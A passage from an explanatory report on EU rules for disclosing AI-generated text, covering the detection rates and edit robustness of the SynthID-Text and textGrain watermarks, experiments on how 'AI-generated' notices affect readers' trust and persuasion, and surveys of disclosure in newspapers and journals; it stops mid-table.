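The detector did little better than guessing on code. Nemecek and colleagues measured how often a random marked sample would score higher than a random unmarked one, where guessing would give 50%. The figures were 78% and 82% for prose, but 55% and 57% for code. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, so there was no watermark in them to detect. Most samples were also short, and for Gemma fewer than 1% reached 200 tokens.

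This failure matters less for the EU rules than the figures for prose, because the European Commission excludes source code from the marking duty.

### What the error rates mean for 1,000 passages

Suppose somebody checks 1,000 passages of 200 tokens each, and 100 of them have the watermark. At the rates for prose, the results would be:

| | Detector reports a mark | Detector reports no mark |
|---|---|---|
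| 100 marked passages | 39 | 61 |
| 900 unmarked passages | 9 | 891 |

The detector flags 48 passages, 39 of them correctly (about 81%). It finds no mark in the other 952, but 61 of those do have one. Readers can therefore infer little about any single text from a negative result, particularly since the unmarked group may include text from other companies' chatbots.

The reliability of a positive result also depends on how common marked text is. If only 10 of the 1,000 passages had the watermark, the detector would find about four of them and wrongly flag about ten others. Most of its positive results would then be wrong, even though its error rates hadn't changed. A positive result is therefore more reliable when a newspaper checks one suspicious press release than when a school runs every essay through a detector.

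A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss even more marked text.

### Why doubling the length helped less than expected

The square-root rule predicts more improvement from longer passages than Nemecek and colleagues measured. If scores follow a bell curve, a threshold with 1% false positives sits 2.33 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. For the detector to find 39% of marked passages at 200 tokens, their average score must be about 2.05 standard deviations above that of unmarked text. Doubling the length to 400 tokens multiplies this difference by √2, to about 2.89. The detector should then find about 71.5% of marked passages, but it found only 56% to 59%.

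The most likely reason is that the rule treats every passage as having the same signal per token, whereas an answer that lists facts has much less than one that tells a story. For example, if the detector finds 69% of one half of the passages at 200 tokens and 9% of the other half, it finds 39% overall. Applying the rule to each half gives about 95% and 18% at 400 tokens, or 56% overall. The split is invented, but it shows that differences between passages could explain the whole gap. Extra length mostly helps with passages that were already fairly easy to detect.

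There may be other reasons too. Longer texts repeat themselves more, and repeated phrases add little new evidence. The answers that reach 400 tokens are also a different set from those that reach 200. And with only about 500 questions, a few high-scoring unmarked answers set the 1% threshold, so the measured rates are probably a little noisy.

### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI announced textGrain on 5 October 2026. Like SynthID-Text, it uses a key and the preceding tokens to influence the choice of each token, but it limits that influence differently.

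In the simplest watermark of this kind, known as Gumbel-max, the key and the preceding tokens fully determine the next token, so a chatbot asked the same question twice would tend to give the same answer. OpenAI's method instead limits how much of the model's randomness the key may use up. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article in *China Science Daily*, relays a simplified example from Li Xiang, the lead researcher on textGrain. A model describing the weather gives "warm" and "cold" a 50% chance each. Half of the possible keys raise "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Across all keys the two words remain equally likely, but any one key favours one of them while leaving the choice partly random.

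Information theory measures this randomness as entropy. A choice between two equally likely words has 1 bit of entropy, and a 70/30 choice has about 0.88 bits. The key in Li's example therefore uses about 12% of the randomness. Using more of it would make the watermark easier to detect, but repeated answers would become more alike.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's tests of the detector with a target of 1% false positives. It found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. The square-root rule would predict about 98% at 400 tokens, so here too the gain was smaller than expected. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics.

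### Why the test results are hard to compare

These figures come from different tests, so they don't show that textGrain is twice as good as SynthID-Text at 200 tokens. OpenAI tested its own method, textGrain, on psychology text, which allows a lot of freedom in wording, while Nemecek and colleagues used a mixture of questions, with two small models and the simplest detector. Either difference could change the result considerably.

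*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) compared SynthID-Text and textGrain on the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, with the same kind of questions. The detectors found 89% of 200-token answers for each method.

| Test | Method | Text | False-positive rate | Marked passages found at 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemecek and colleagues | SynthID-Text | Answers to open-ended questions | 1% | 39% |
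| OpenAI, reported by Rijo | textGrain | Psychology | 1% (target) | About 80% |
| Sander and colleagues | SynthID-Text | Answers to requests for simple explanations | 0.1% | 89% |
| Sander and colleagues | textGrain | Answers to requests for simple explanations | 0.1% | 89% |

The gap between the two SynthID-Text results is larger than it looks, because Sander and colleagues allowed only a tenth as many false positives. Under that stricter limit, the 39% would fall to perhaps 15% or 20%. The model, the questions and the randomness settings all affect how many open choices a text contains, and the two teams may also have set the watermark to different strengths. SynthID-Text therefore has no single detection rate, and a company that quotes one needs to specify the test conditions.

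How a company runs its model also affects detection. Many systems save time through speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. When Sander and colleagues switched it on, their detection rate fell from 89% to 50% for SynthID-Text and from 89% to 67% for textGrain. Another way of combining textGrain with speculative decoding kept the rate at 84% but lost some of the speed. The researchers work at Meta and were promoting their own watermark, TextSeal2, whose rate fell only from 91% to 89%. Still, the results suggest that a watermark can be noticeably less detectable in a fast commercial service than in a laboratory.

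Theory also gives a reason to expect textGrain to have trouble with heavily edited text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, considered very long texts of n tokens. After editing, a share of about n⁻ᵖ of the tokens still has the watermark, and the model's freedom at each token is about n⁻ᑫ, so a higher p means heavier editing and a higher q means more predictable text. They proved that a detector can find textGrain's watermark when p + q is below 1/2 but not when it is above. It can find the Gumbel-max watermark whenever 2p + q is below 1. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.4, for example, a detector could find the Gumbel-max watermark but not textGrain's.

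The proof doesn't give a detection rate for a 300-word notice, and it doesn't cover SynthID-Text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute the weakness to one detail of the design, the fixed number of options the key selects from at each token, rather than to the budget itself. OpenAI could perhaps improve that detail.

Most of the evidence so far concerns English. Li told *China Science Daily* that settings tuned for English can't simply be transferred to Chinese, and Nemecek and colleagues cite tests in 11 languages in which both text quality and detection varied. The EU has 24 official languages, and a town in Estonia or Malta can't assume that the detection rates measured for English apply to its own text.

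### How much editing the watermark survives

OpenAI also published detection rates for edited text. Its detector found the watermark in 92% of 400-token texts before editing, in 66% after 10% of the words were replaced with synonyms, and in 17% after 25% were replaced. Each replaced word disrupts more than one score, because the detector also needs that word to recalculate the values of the next few tokens.

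In the 300-word flood text, 10% is 30 words. An official who adapts a chatbot's draft to the town's usual style could easily change that many without thinking of it as a rewrite. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't completely remove its watermark, while replacing every word will. That is plausible, but the company gives no rates for the many degrees of editing in between. Rates for textGrain don't necessarily apply to Claude.

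If an official writes a text and asks Claude only to fix the grammar, the watermark can exist only in the few words that Claude chose, which Anthropic says may be too few to detect. Axios raised the problem of press offices finding an AI mark on their own drafts. This is less likely after light corrections than after translations or heavy rewrites, but nobody has published good figures for texts that mix human and AI wording. Anthropic watermarks translations, even though the European Commission doesn't require it, because Claude chooses every word.

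### Whether the watermark makes writing worse

Nemecek and colleagues decided in advance how large a difference in quality would matter, and watermarked prose stayed within every limit. The watermark changed perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, by 0.3% for both models. On Llama, changing the random seed made a bigger difference. Another language model compared answers in pairs without being told which was marked, and chose the marked ones 50.1% and 51.5% of the time. Human judges might have noticed something the model did not detect, but these results make a large effect unlikely.

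The results for code were slightly less reassuring. On Gemma, 61.8% of the marked programs passed their tests, against 61.4% of the unmarked ones. On Llama, 60.7% passed with the watermark and 63.8% without it, and changing the seed didn't produce a similar drop. The drop was small, about three percentage points on one of two models, but it was reasonable for programmers to worry about it.

Google tested the effect on a much larger scale by comparing users' ratings across nearly 20 million Gemini responses, and found no significant difference. It ran the test itself and published only overall results. OpenAI likewise reports no meaningful loss of performance in its Astra model with textGrain.

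Individual watermarked answers can be as good as unwatermarked ones while repeated answers become more alike, because the same key keeps influencing the same choices. Someone asking a chatbot for ten slogans would be more likely to notice this than someone asking for one flood notice.

### How Google, Anthropic and OpenAI use watermarks

Google has used the SynthID-Text watermark in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. The detector can classify text as watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain. Google has published the method and released software that anyone can test on other models. But outsiders don't have the key to Gemini's watermark, so they can't use that software to measure how well the deployed version works.

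Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark all their text by default, worldwide, with no way for users to turn it off. It said it included other regions because it didn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to the EU. The watermark also applies to Claude models that customers use through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services.

Older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply. In early December, Anthropic listed 19 models that support the watermark, going back to Claude Opus 3. It warned that the watermark may be unreliable for six of the older models if a developer changes certain settings. Its detector was still in a private preview, open only to approved organisations.

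OpenAI took a more limited approach. In October, it said it would add the watermark over the following weeks to text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for eligible users in the EU. Companies that build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. If the town got its chatbot from a small software firm that used this interface, the flood text might have no watermark because the firm never changed the setting.

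Only approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use OpenAI's detector, and it reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarks and their detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". Li expects textGrain to be useful mainly against people who copy and paste a chatbot's answer unchanged.

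OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the company's concerns included that a detector used at scale would wrongly flag many people even with a low error rate, and that watermarking could affect non-native speakers, who rely more on AI to help them write. Both problems remain, although restricting access to the detector means fewer people could misuse a false alarm.

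### The reaction in August 2026

Anthropic's announcement caused far more fuss than Google's had two years earlier. Thousands of people discussed it online, and some cancelled their subscriptions. A tool that supposedly removed the watermark got more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week, though nobody had published evidence that it worked.

Many users thought the watermark would make Claude choose worse words. Sean Goedecke replied on his blog that this misunderstands the method. If Claude would choose "overcast" 80% of the time and "grey" 20% of the time, the watermark doesn't change those rates. Uuk reports that two co-chairs of the EU Code also rejected the complaint. One of them, Kalina Bontcheva, said quality suffers only in very short texts, and the Code exempts those under 200 tokens. Measurements of prose mostly support these replies, but it would be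 too strong to say that the watermark has no effect on the quality of code.

Some people also feared that the watermark secretly identified the user. Anthropic says it contains nothing about the person, organisation or conversation, and the published method stores no such information. But Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could identify customers by giving each of them a different key. There is no evidence that Anthropic does this. Nobody outside the company can rule it out by studying Claude's text, though an independent audit of the keys could.

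The detection rates for edited text suggest that the watermark is neither trivial to remove, as some critics claimed, nor impossible to escape, as others did.

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, asked why users outside the EU should get the watermark, since Anthropic could add it without retraining its models. Someone replied that people in the EU may use text that Claude produced elsewhere. OpenAI's decision to start with EU users shows that a regional default is possible, though text generated in New York and published in Paris might then have no mark.

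Outsiders can directly check Anthropic's assurance that the text contains no hidden characters, and inspections so far have found none. To judge its other assurances, they have to rely on tests of similar systems. Nemecek and colleagues want companies to release matching samples of marked and unmarked text, the settings they use, and a detector that reports a score. Anthropic already has everything it needs to produce those samples, which would settle the argument about quality much faster than more blog posts.

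## What experiments show about visible notices

Most readers have no access to a watermark detector, so a resident on the town's website will usually learn that AI wrote a text only from a visible notice. EU law requires the notice to inform readers of the text's origin. Many experiments measure whether a notice makes readers believe the text less or think less of its publisher. The law requires neither effect, so these results are not a test of whether notices work.

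Sekwenz argues that a label's value depends on whether people notice it, understand it and interpret it appropriately. Noticing and understanding are closest to what the law requires, but researchers have published less about them than about trust.

### Noticing where a text came from

In the EU's icon tests, versions with a word did better than the letters "AI" alone, though every design was easy to notice. The tests also measured understanding, trust and perceived authenticity. The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports that adding a word improved the results on every measure, while the Code mentions significant improvements only in noticeability and clarity. Both can be true if the other gains were small. Neither document gives the number of participants or the size of the improvement, although the Code's drafters promised to publish the full study.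 The town therefore can't tell how many more residents would notice an icon with a word.

Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Synthetic Content*, asked 911 people to judge social media posts that had either no label or one of ten labels, which differed in tone, colour, position and level of detail. Labels significantly increased people's belief that AI had generated or edited the content, and people trusted some designs more than others. The researchers were mainly interested in content such as deepfakes, so this is only indirect evidence about a notice placed above a 300-word text.

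An experiment on persuasion provides better evidence for text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed each of 1,601 Americans a short message that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written in favour of a public policy. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model wrote the message, told another that a human policy expert wrote it, and told the third nothing about who wrote it.

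Without a label, 31% of people thought AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. With the AI label, 94.6% thought AI had written it. The label therefore roughly tripled the share of people who knew the origin of the text, which is the effect the law is meant to have. This effect is far larger than any effect on belief or persuasion in the experiments below.

People believed the false label almost as often as the correct one. Of those told that a human expert had written the message, 89.3% believed it. Readers seem to accept whatever authorship label they see, so the harm from a wrong notice can be about as large as the benefit from a correct one.

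### What readers think "AI-generated" means

Readers who notice an "AI-generated" label can still misunderstand how much the AI did. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, asked people in the United States and Britain what the label meant. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), respondents agreed most that AI had written the whole article (5.11 on average). They agreed less that AI had checked the facts (3.63) or chosen the topic (3.29).

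The researchers also tested this indirectly. About 3,000 people rated ten news headlines for accuracy and for how willing they would be to share them, on 6-point scales. Some saw the label "Text generated by Artificial Intelligence" without an explanation. Others first read one of three definitions:

| What researchers told people the label meant | Effect on ratings, compared with no label |
|---|---|
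| No definition | Down 0.10 points |
| A journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style | No significant change |
| A journalist chose the topic and sources, and AI wrote a first draft | No significant change |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | Down 0.08 points |

People who got no definition of the label reacted much like those who were told that AI had done everything. Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers assume full automation unless told otherwise.

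That assumption is roughly correct for the EU's "generated" icon, which the European Commission reserves for content with no human-created elements and no human editorial control, apart from the prompt. The "modified" icon is for existing human-made content that AI has partly changed. Neither fits a chatbot's draft that the official has half rewritten. The Commission allows added wording alongside the basic icon, so the town could use that icon with a note such as "first draft written with AI".

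More modest wording may not always help. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed 547 people a written message and varied who had supposedly written it. They found an "AI penalty" both when AI was said to have written the whole message and when it was said to have only helped. The difference from Altay and Gilardi's result may come from the material. People may not mind a journalist using AI to tidy up a headline, but they may expect someone who writes to them to choose the words.

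### Whether a notice makes text less persuasive

Gallegos and colleagues chose four policies on which few Americans had firm opinions, such as paying college athletes and researching ways to cool the climate artificially. People rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message. On average, the messages changed support by 9.74 points.

The AI label made almost no difference. Support rose by 0.11 points more among people who saw the AI label than among those who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the unfavourable end of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. Messages attributed to AI increased support by 1.04 points less than messages attributed to a human expert, but this difference could easily be chance. When the researchers excluded people who didn't believe the label, the difference grew to 1.82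 points but was still not quite statistically significant.

The comparison with no label matters more for the law, because human-written text normally has no notice. The comparison with a human expert is useful mainly for a possible difference by age. Older people responded less to the AI label than to the human one, by 3.13 points. The researchers tested five characteristics, so they were fairly likely to find one such difference by chance, and this one was only just statistically significant after they corrected for that.

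The label's wording may have softened its effect, because Gallegos and colleagues described the author as an "expert" AI model, which an ordinary notice would not do. The messages were also full of evidence, and the researchers had corrected their factual errors. The researchers suspect that a label would weaken AI text more if the text imitated a personal story. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to a notice on a false or emotional text.

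*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested a plainer notice in Britain in mid-2024. The 3,861 participants came from a panel recruited by randomly selecting addresses, so they represent the public better than volunteers on a survey website. Everyone read an article, laid out like a BBC News page, about universal basic income (a regular payment to every citizen). For half of them, the article ended with a small "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

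On a 5-point scale, support for basic income was 0.022 points lower in the group with the notice, a difference indistinguishable from no effect. The notice did slightly reduce people's interest in learning more about the policy, by 0.096 points on a 4-point scale.

This agrees with the American result but is weaker evidence about persuasion. Wang and colleagues measured support only after participants had read the article, and all of them read some version of it. If the article changed nobody's mind, the notice had no persuasive effect to reduce. Gallegos and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring support twice.

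Together, the two experiments suggest that a notice would do little to protect residents from a persuasive text about, say, the cost of a new flood wall. Residents would know that AI had written the text, but it would probably still persuade most of them.

### Whether readers think labelled text is less accurate

Notices have a small but fairly consistent effect on perceived accuracy. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, in 2023, about 2,000 Americans saw 16 headlines in the format of Facebook posts. Half the stories were true and half were false. ChatGPT had rewritten half the headlines, and people had written the others. Labelling all the AI headlines reduced their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points on a 6-point scale. People were also slightly less willing to share them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

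The label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, so it didn't help participants tell the two apart. They were already moderately good at that, rating true headlines 1.32 points higher than false ones.

A label reading "False" reduced ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 0.56 points, compared with 0.17 points for the AI label. Altay and Gilardi therefore recommend that false AI-generated content be labelled as false, not only as AI-generated. That would require somebody to check the facts as well as identify whether AI generated the content.

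When the researchers wrongly labelled human-written headlines as AI-generated, ratings also fell, by 0.12 to 0.20 points depending on the comparison. If the town put a notice on every page to be safe, its human-written advice would probably lose a little credibility too.

People rated ChatGPT's unlabelled headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human versions of the same stories. The label roughly cancelled out that advantage, which suggests that readers react more to the idea of AI authorship than to the quality of the writing.

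The table compares the effects on perceived accuracy, converted to a share of each rating scale's full range.

| Experiment | Participants | Material | Notice | Change in perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi, first experiment | About 2,000, US | 16 headlines | AI generated the article | −4.2% |
| Altay and Gilardi, second experiment | About 3,000, US and UK | 10 headlines | AI generated the text | −2.4% |
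| Wang and colleagues | 3,861, Britain | News article | ChatGPT generated the report | −4.1% |
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601, US | Policy message | An expert AI model wrote the message | No significant change |

Wang and colleagues think earlier experiments may have disagreed because many used volunteers. This can't be the whole explanation, since Altay and Gilardi recruited volunteers from the same survey website as Gallegos and colleagues and still found an effect. The word "expert" may explain part of the difference. The American persuasion experiment was also smaller, so it could more easily have missed a drop of a few percent.

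Familiarity with AI seems to reduce the label's effect. Before showing the article, Wang and colleagues gave half their participants a short explanation of generative AI and its growing use in news. They expected this to make people more suspicious of the label, but it did the opposite. The label lowered accuracy ratings by 0.163 points on average, and its effect differed by 0.160 points between the two groups, which implies a drop of about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it.

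Another possible remedy is to list the AI's sources. Altay and Gilardi describe an American study by Toff and Simon in which readers found full news articles less trustworthy with an AI label, but the effect was much smaller when they also saw such a list. The town could likewise link its flood advice to the official flood map.

A small loss of belief is harmful if the text is accurate but may be useful if it is wrong, and under EU rules the town owes a notice only on text that nobody has properly reviewed. Medical advice shows why some doubt can be useful. Glessmer (2025) quotes a study by Shekar and colleagues, whose title says that people "overtrust" AI-generated medical advice. Participants rated AI answers at least as highly as doctors' answers, particularly when the answers were accurate, but trusted answers more when the researchers attributed them to a doctor. Attributing an answer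 to a doctor who had used AI brought no significant improvement.

### How disclosure affects trust in the author

Readers may also think less of the person or organisation that used AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Trust fell in every experiment when somebody disclosed using AI. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three of the results:

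- Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted a company 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

These drops aren't directly comparable with the effects on accuracy, although they look much larger. The drops are probably relative to the average trust rating rather than to the whole scale. The questions also differ, since a resident could accept that the flood advice is correct and still think the town should have written it itself.

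Schilke and Reimann tried gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed the result, but trust still fell. According to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026), they attribute the loss to a feeling that using AI is less legitimate. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), they explain that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking.

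The town still has a reason to disclose its use of AI. In the same experiments, trust fell further when a third party revealed the use of AI, for example with a detector, than when the user disclosed it. This matters more now that AI companies watermark their text, because an approved newspaper or researcher could check the town's website and publish the result.

The penalty also depends on the kind of writing. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), researchers told 261 people that a fictitious author had used AI for six kinds of writing. Participants rated the author as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable, especially for emotional and personal writing. People who knew more about AI were more tolerant, and some approved. An AI label would probably do less damage to a practical notice about flood defences than to the mayor's letter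 of condolence to a flooded family.

In news, the effect of a notice may depend on how detailed it is. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 40 people read political and lifestyle articles with no AI notice, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Trust and subscriptions fell only with the detailed notice. People checked sources more often with either notice than with none, and most often with the detailed one. Still, about two thirds preferred the detailed notice, and most of the others wanted a short notice with more information on request.

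With 40 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a 4% drop in trust after a one-line notice, so it doesn't show that short notices are harmless. The source-checking result is more interesting because the experiment measured what people did as well as what they thought. If a notice prompts a resident to look at the flood map, it helps them make an informed decision, whether or not it changes their opinion of the text.

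*Uneven Use, Similar Trust* also cites a 2026 study by Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese, who found a similar loss of trust when news organisations used AI. In advertising, however, another research team found that disclosure could help or harm.

### Reading in a survey and reading a website

Participants in these experiments read the text much more carefully than most people read a council website. Wang and colleagues asked everyone to read the article carefully, so most would have reached the notice at the end. A resident who wants only the emergency number may leave after two lines. Gallegos and colleagues paid their 1,725 participants and still excluded 124 of them for failing an attention check. Their 94.6% is therefore probably close to the most a notice could achieve.

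The fewer people see a notice, the smaller its average effect on belief. For example, if a notice lowers perceived accuracy by 4% among people who notice it, and only half the visitors do, the average drop across all visitors is 2%. The effect is therefore probably smaller on a page that people skim than in surveys, unless seeing notices repeatedly makes readers more suspicious.

These experiments show very little about the effect of seeing notices repeatedly. Participants saw one article or a handful of headlines, once, within a few minutes. Someone who sees "AI-generated" every day for a year might stop noticing it or come to regard it as normal. The British result with the short explanation points towards the second possibility. Schilke and Reimann think the loss of trust may fade as AI becomes more common, but say this is still unclear. Since most of the data on notices come from 2023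 and 2024, some of that change may already have happened. In mid-2024, 53% of the people Wang and colleagues asked had heard only a little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure.

Asking people what they think of notices is a poor substitute for testing the notices. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, 62.3% predicted that AI labels would lower their belief in a headline, but the measured drop was small. The Horst Görtz Institute's *AI labels in practice* describes research on labelled images in which participants initially found the labels helpful but changed their minds when they had to use them.

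Many experiments also show everyone the same text and change only the label. This isolates the label's effect, but *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that it can't show how readers respond to differences between human and AI writing. Altay and Gilardi are an exception because they varied both the label and whether a human or an AI wrote the text.

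The participants also came from few countries. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* notes that the disclosure experiments it reviews used American, Dutch and British samples. The EU's rules apply in 27 countries, where trust in government and the press varies, so a 4% drop in Britain is only a rough guide to what would happen in Romania.

### What readers infer when there is no notice

If some texts have a notice, readers may conclude that the others are more reliable or that people wrote them. Researchers first saw a similar effect in fact-checking, when labelling some false news as false made people more likely to believe the false news that had no label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports that this "implied truth effect" persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

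Altay and Gilardi looked for a similar effect with AI labels and didn't find one. In their first experiment, unlabelled headlines got about the same ratings whether or not other headlines had labels, even when half the AI headlines had no label. In the second experiment, unlabelled headlines scored 0.04 points higher when others had labels, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The second result is less reassuring than it looks because the researchers had told everyone, including the group that saw no labels, that any AI headlines would be labelled. Both groups had the same reason to assume that an unlabelled headline was human-written, so comparing them can't show the effect of that assumption. The first experiment is the better test because it included no such promise.

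Both experiments measured whether people believed unlabelled headlines and would share them, but not who people thought had written them. Altay and Gilardi suggest that people assume human authorship by default. Gallegos and colleagues asked directly, and only 39% of the people who saw no label thought a person had written the message. But those people saw no labelled messages alongside it. If they had, more of them might have taken the missing notice as a sign of a human author.

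Some evidence suggests that AI labels have a larger effect when people think they are seeing both AI and human writing. Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles, attributed either to a person or to AI. The AI attribution reduced trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture. In an American experiment by Longoni and colleagues, which Altay and Gilardi cite, AI labels on headlines lowered perceived accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when each participant saw only one kind of label, and by 3.63 points when participants saw both AI and human labels.

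Real websites usually mix AI-generated and human-written text, so experiments that show people a single text may underestimate how much a notice affects the text below it. These experiments also give people no chance to form expectations about the rest of a site. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labels on social media, warns that people may find AI-generated content more truthful when it has no label, though its data come from posts with images and video.

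AlgoSoc, a research programme that advised the Code's drafters, also warned that readers could take a missing label to mean that a person created the content. EU law makes this mistake especially easy with text. Suppose the town publishes ten pages of AI-written flood advice, and its flood engineer properly reviews eight of them. If the town accepts editorial responsibility, only the other two need a notice. A resident who sees those two notices could reasonably conclude that people wrote the other eight pages.

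## How notices and metadata are used in practice

Notices on AI-generated text seem to be rare outside experiments. In studies of American newspapers and scientific journals, only a few per cent of the texts that probably involved AI had a notice. Both sets of data were collected before the EU's rules began to apply, so they mostly show what happens when disclosure depends on the policies of editors and journals.

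### Newspapers

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers for *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They started with a list of 6,175 newspaper websites and kept those with a working RSS feed, a machine-readable list of a site's newest articles. About twice a week from mid-June to mid-September 2025, they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each site. Most of the newspapers were local or regional, and the method missed print-only papers.

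Pangram, a commercial detector, then classified each article as human-written, AI-generated or mixed, based on the writing itself rather than a watermark. It flagged about 9% of the articles, slightly more than half of those as AI-generated and the rest as mixed.

The researchers read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, to count notices. Seven (3.5%) disclosed the use of AI. Given the sample size, the true figure could plausibly be between 1.7% and 7%. Russell and colleagues also report that 94% of publishers did not disclose AI use, but that figure is about policies, not notices on articles. Twelve of the 200 newspapers had a public policy that allowed AI, two had one that banned it, and the other 186 had none that the researchers could find. A policy on a separate page is little help to someone reading an article.

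AI use varied by newspaper circulation, language and topic. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles in newspapers with a circulation below 100,000, but 1.7% in larger ones. It flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, compared with 8% of those in English. Weather reports had the highest average AI score of any topic. The weather result matters for the EU's rules because the European Commission gives a storm warning as an example of text that informs the public.

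The researchers also fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had classified as AI-generated and 100 it had classified as human-written. They found false claims, such as invented quotes and wrong statistics, in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. Under EU law, a publisher can leave out the notice only if someone has properly reviewed the text, and many articles in the first group would probably not have qualified.

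A newspaper may not know that a text needs a notice. At three national papers, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of other articles, and most of the flagged opinion writers were occasional contributors, such as politicians and executives. Reporters also quote statements that other people wrote with AI. Russell and colleagues suggest that newspapers ask outside contributors to declare any use of AI when they submit an article.

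### How detector errors affect the count

False alarms make disclosure look rarer than it is, because the writer of a human-written article has no AI use to disclose. They probably don't change the newspaper study's result much. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly anyone was using ChatGPT. At that error rate, about two of the 200 articles would be false alarms.

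Of 500 articles that Pangram had classified as AI-generated, a second detector, GPTZero, classified 108 as human-written. If GPTZero was right about all 108, and the same proportion of the 200 articles were false alarms, the seven notices would be on 4.5% of the remaining 157 articles. Even if half of the 200 were human-written, the disclosure rate would be only 7%.

Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, so an independent repeat would be useful. But the team also checked the work of ten reporters with several flagged articles, going back to before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged almost none of their older work and 40% of their 2025 articles, so it was probably not just reacting to their writing styles. None of the ten disclosed using AI.

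AI text that Pangram misses is harder to account for. If an editor rewrites a chatbot's draft so thoroughly that Pangram classifies it as human, the article is left out of the sample of 200, and nobody knows how often such articles have a notice.

The detector also can't determine what the AI did. In a "mixed" article, a chatbot could have written two paragraphs or polished the whole text. EU law might require a notice in the first case but not the second, so 3.5% is not an estimate of how many newspapers would comply with Article 50.

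### Research papers

Scientific journals are a useful comparison because most already require disclosure. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025, about 70% had a policy on authors' use of AI, and nearly all of those policies allowed it only if authors declared it.

Researchers searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or about 0.1%, included a statement that AI had helped with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. A program searched the papers for terms such as "ChatGPT", and a language model then separated statements about writing from those about AI used in the research itself.

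The 0.1% is a share of all papers, including those written without AI. To estimate how many used AI, He and Bu relied on the fact that chatbots use certain words more often than people do. They counted the adjectives in large groups of abstracts and calculated which mixture of human and AI writing best explained the totals. For the first quarter of 2025, the estimated share of AI writing was about 40 times the disclosure rate, which implies roughly 17%.

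Errors in this method affect the 17% estimate but not the count of 76 declarations. If the estimate were double the true figure, one in 20 papers with AI writing would have declared it instead of one in 40. The method can't identify which papers contain AI writing, and it may mistake formulaic technical prose or the English of non-native speakers for AI writing. However, three other detection methods showed similar trends, so errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between use and declaration.

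A few journals ask authors to declare AI use only in the cover letter or the submission system, so an author can follow the policy and still publish a paper with no visible notice. The count of 76 covers only the methods and acknowledgements sections, so it may also have missed statements that some journals place just before the references.

About two thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy. Since about 70% of the journals had one, this is roughly the share to expect if the policies made no difference. The comparison is crude because journals publish different numbers of papers, and some policies may have been too new to have much effect.

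He and Bu suggest that authors may not know which uses of AI they have to declare, or may fear that editors and colleagues will think less of their work. This fear seems reasonable, because trust fell whenever somebody disclosed using AI in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. An author who expects disclosure to count against them, and thinks detection is unlikely, has a fairly strong reason not to disclose.

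### The forms that notices take

Whether a notice is still there when the text reaches its next reader depends on where the writer or publisher put it.

| Form of notice | Example | What happens when someone copies the text |
|---|---|---|
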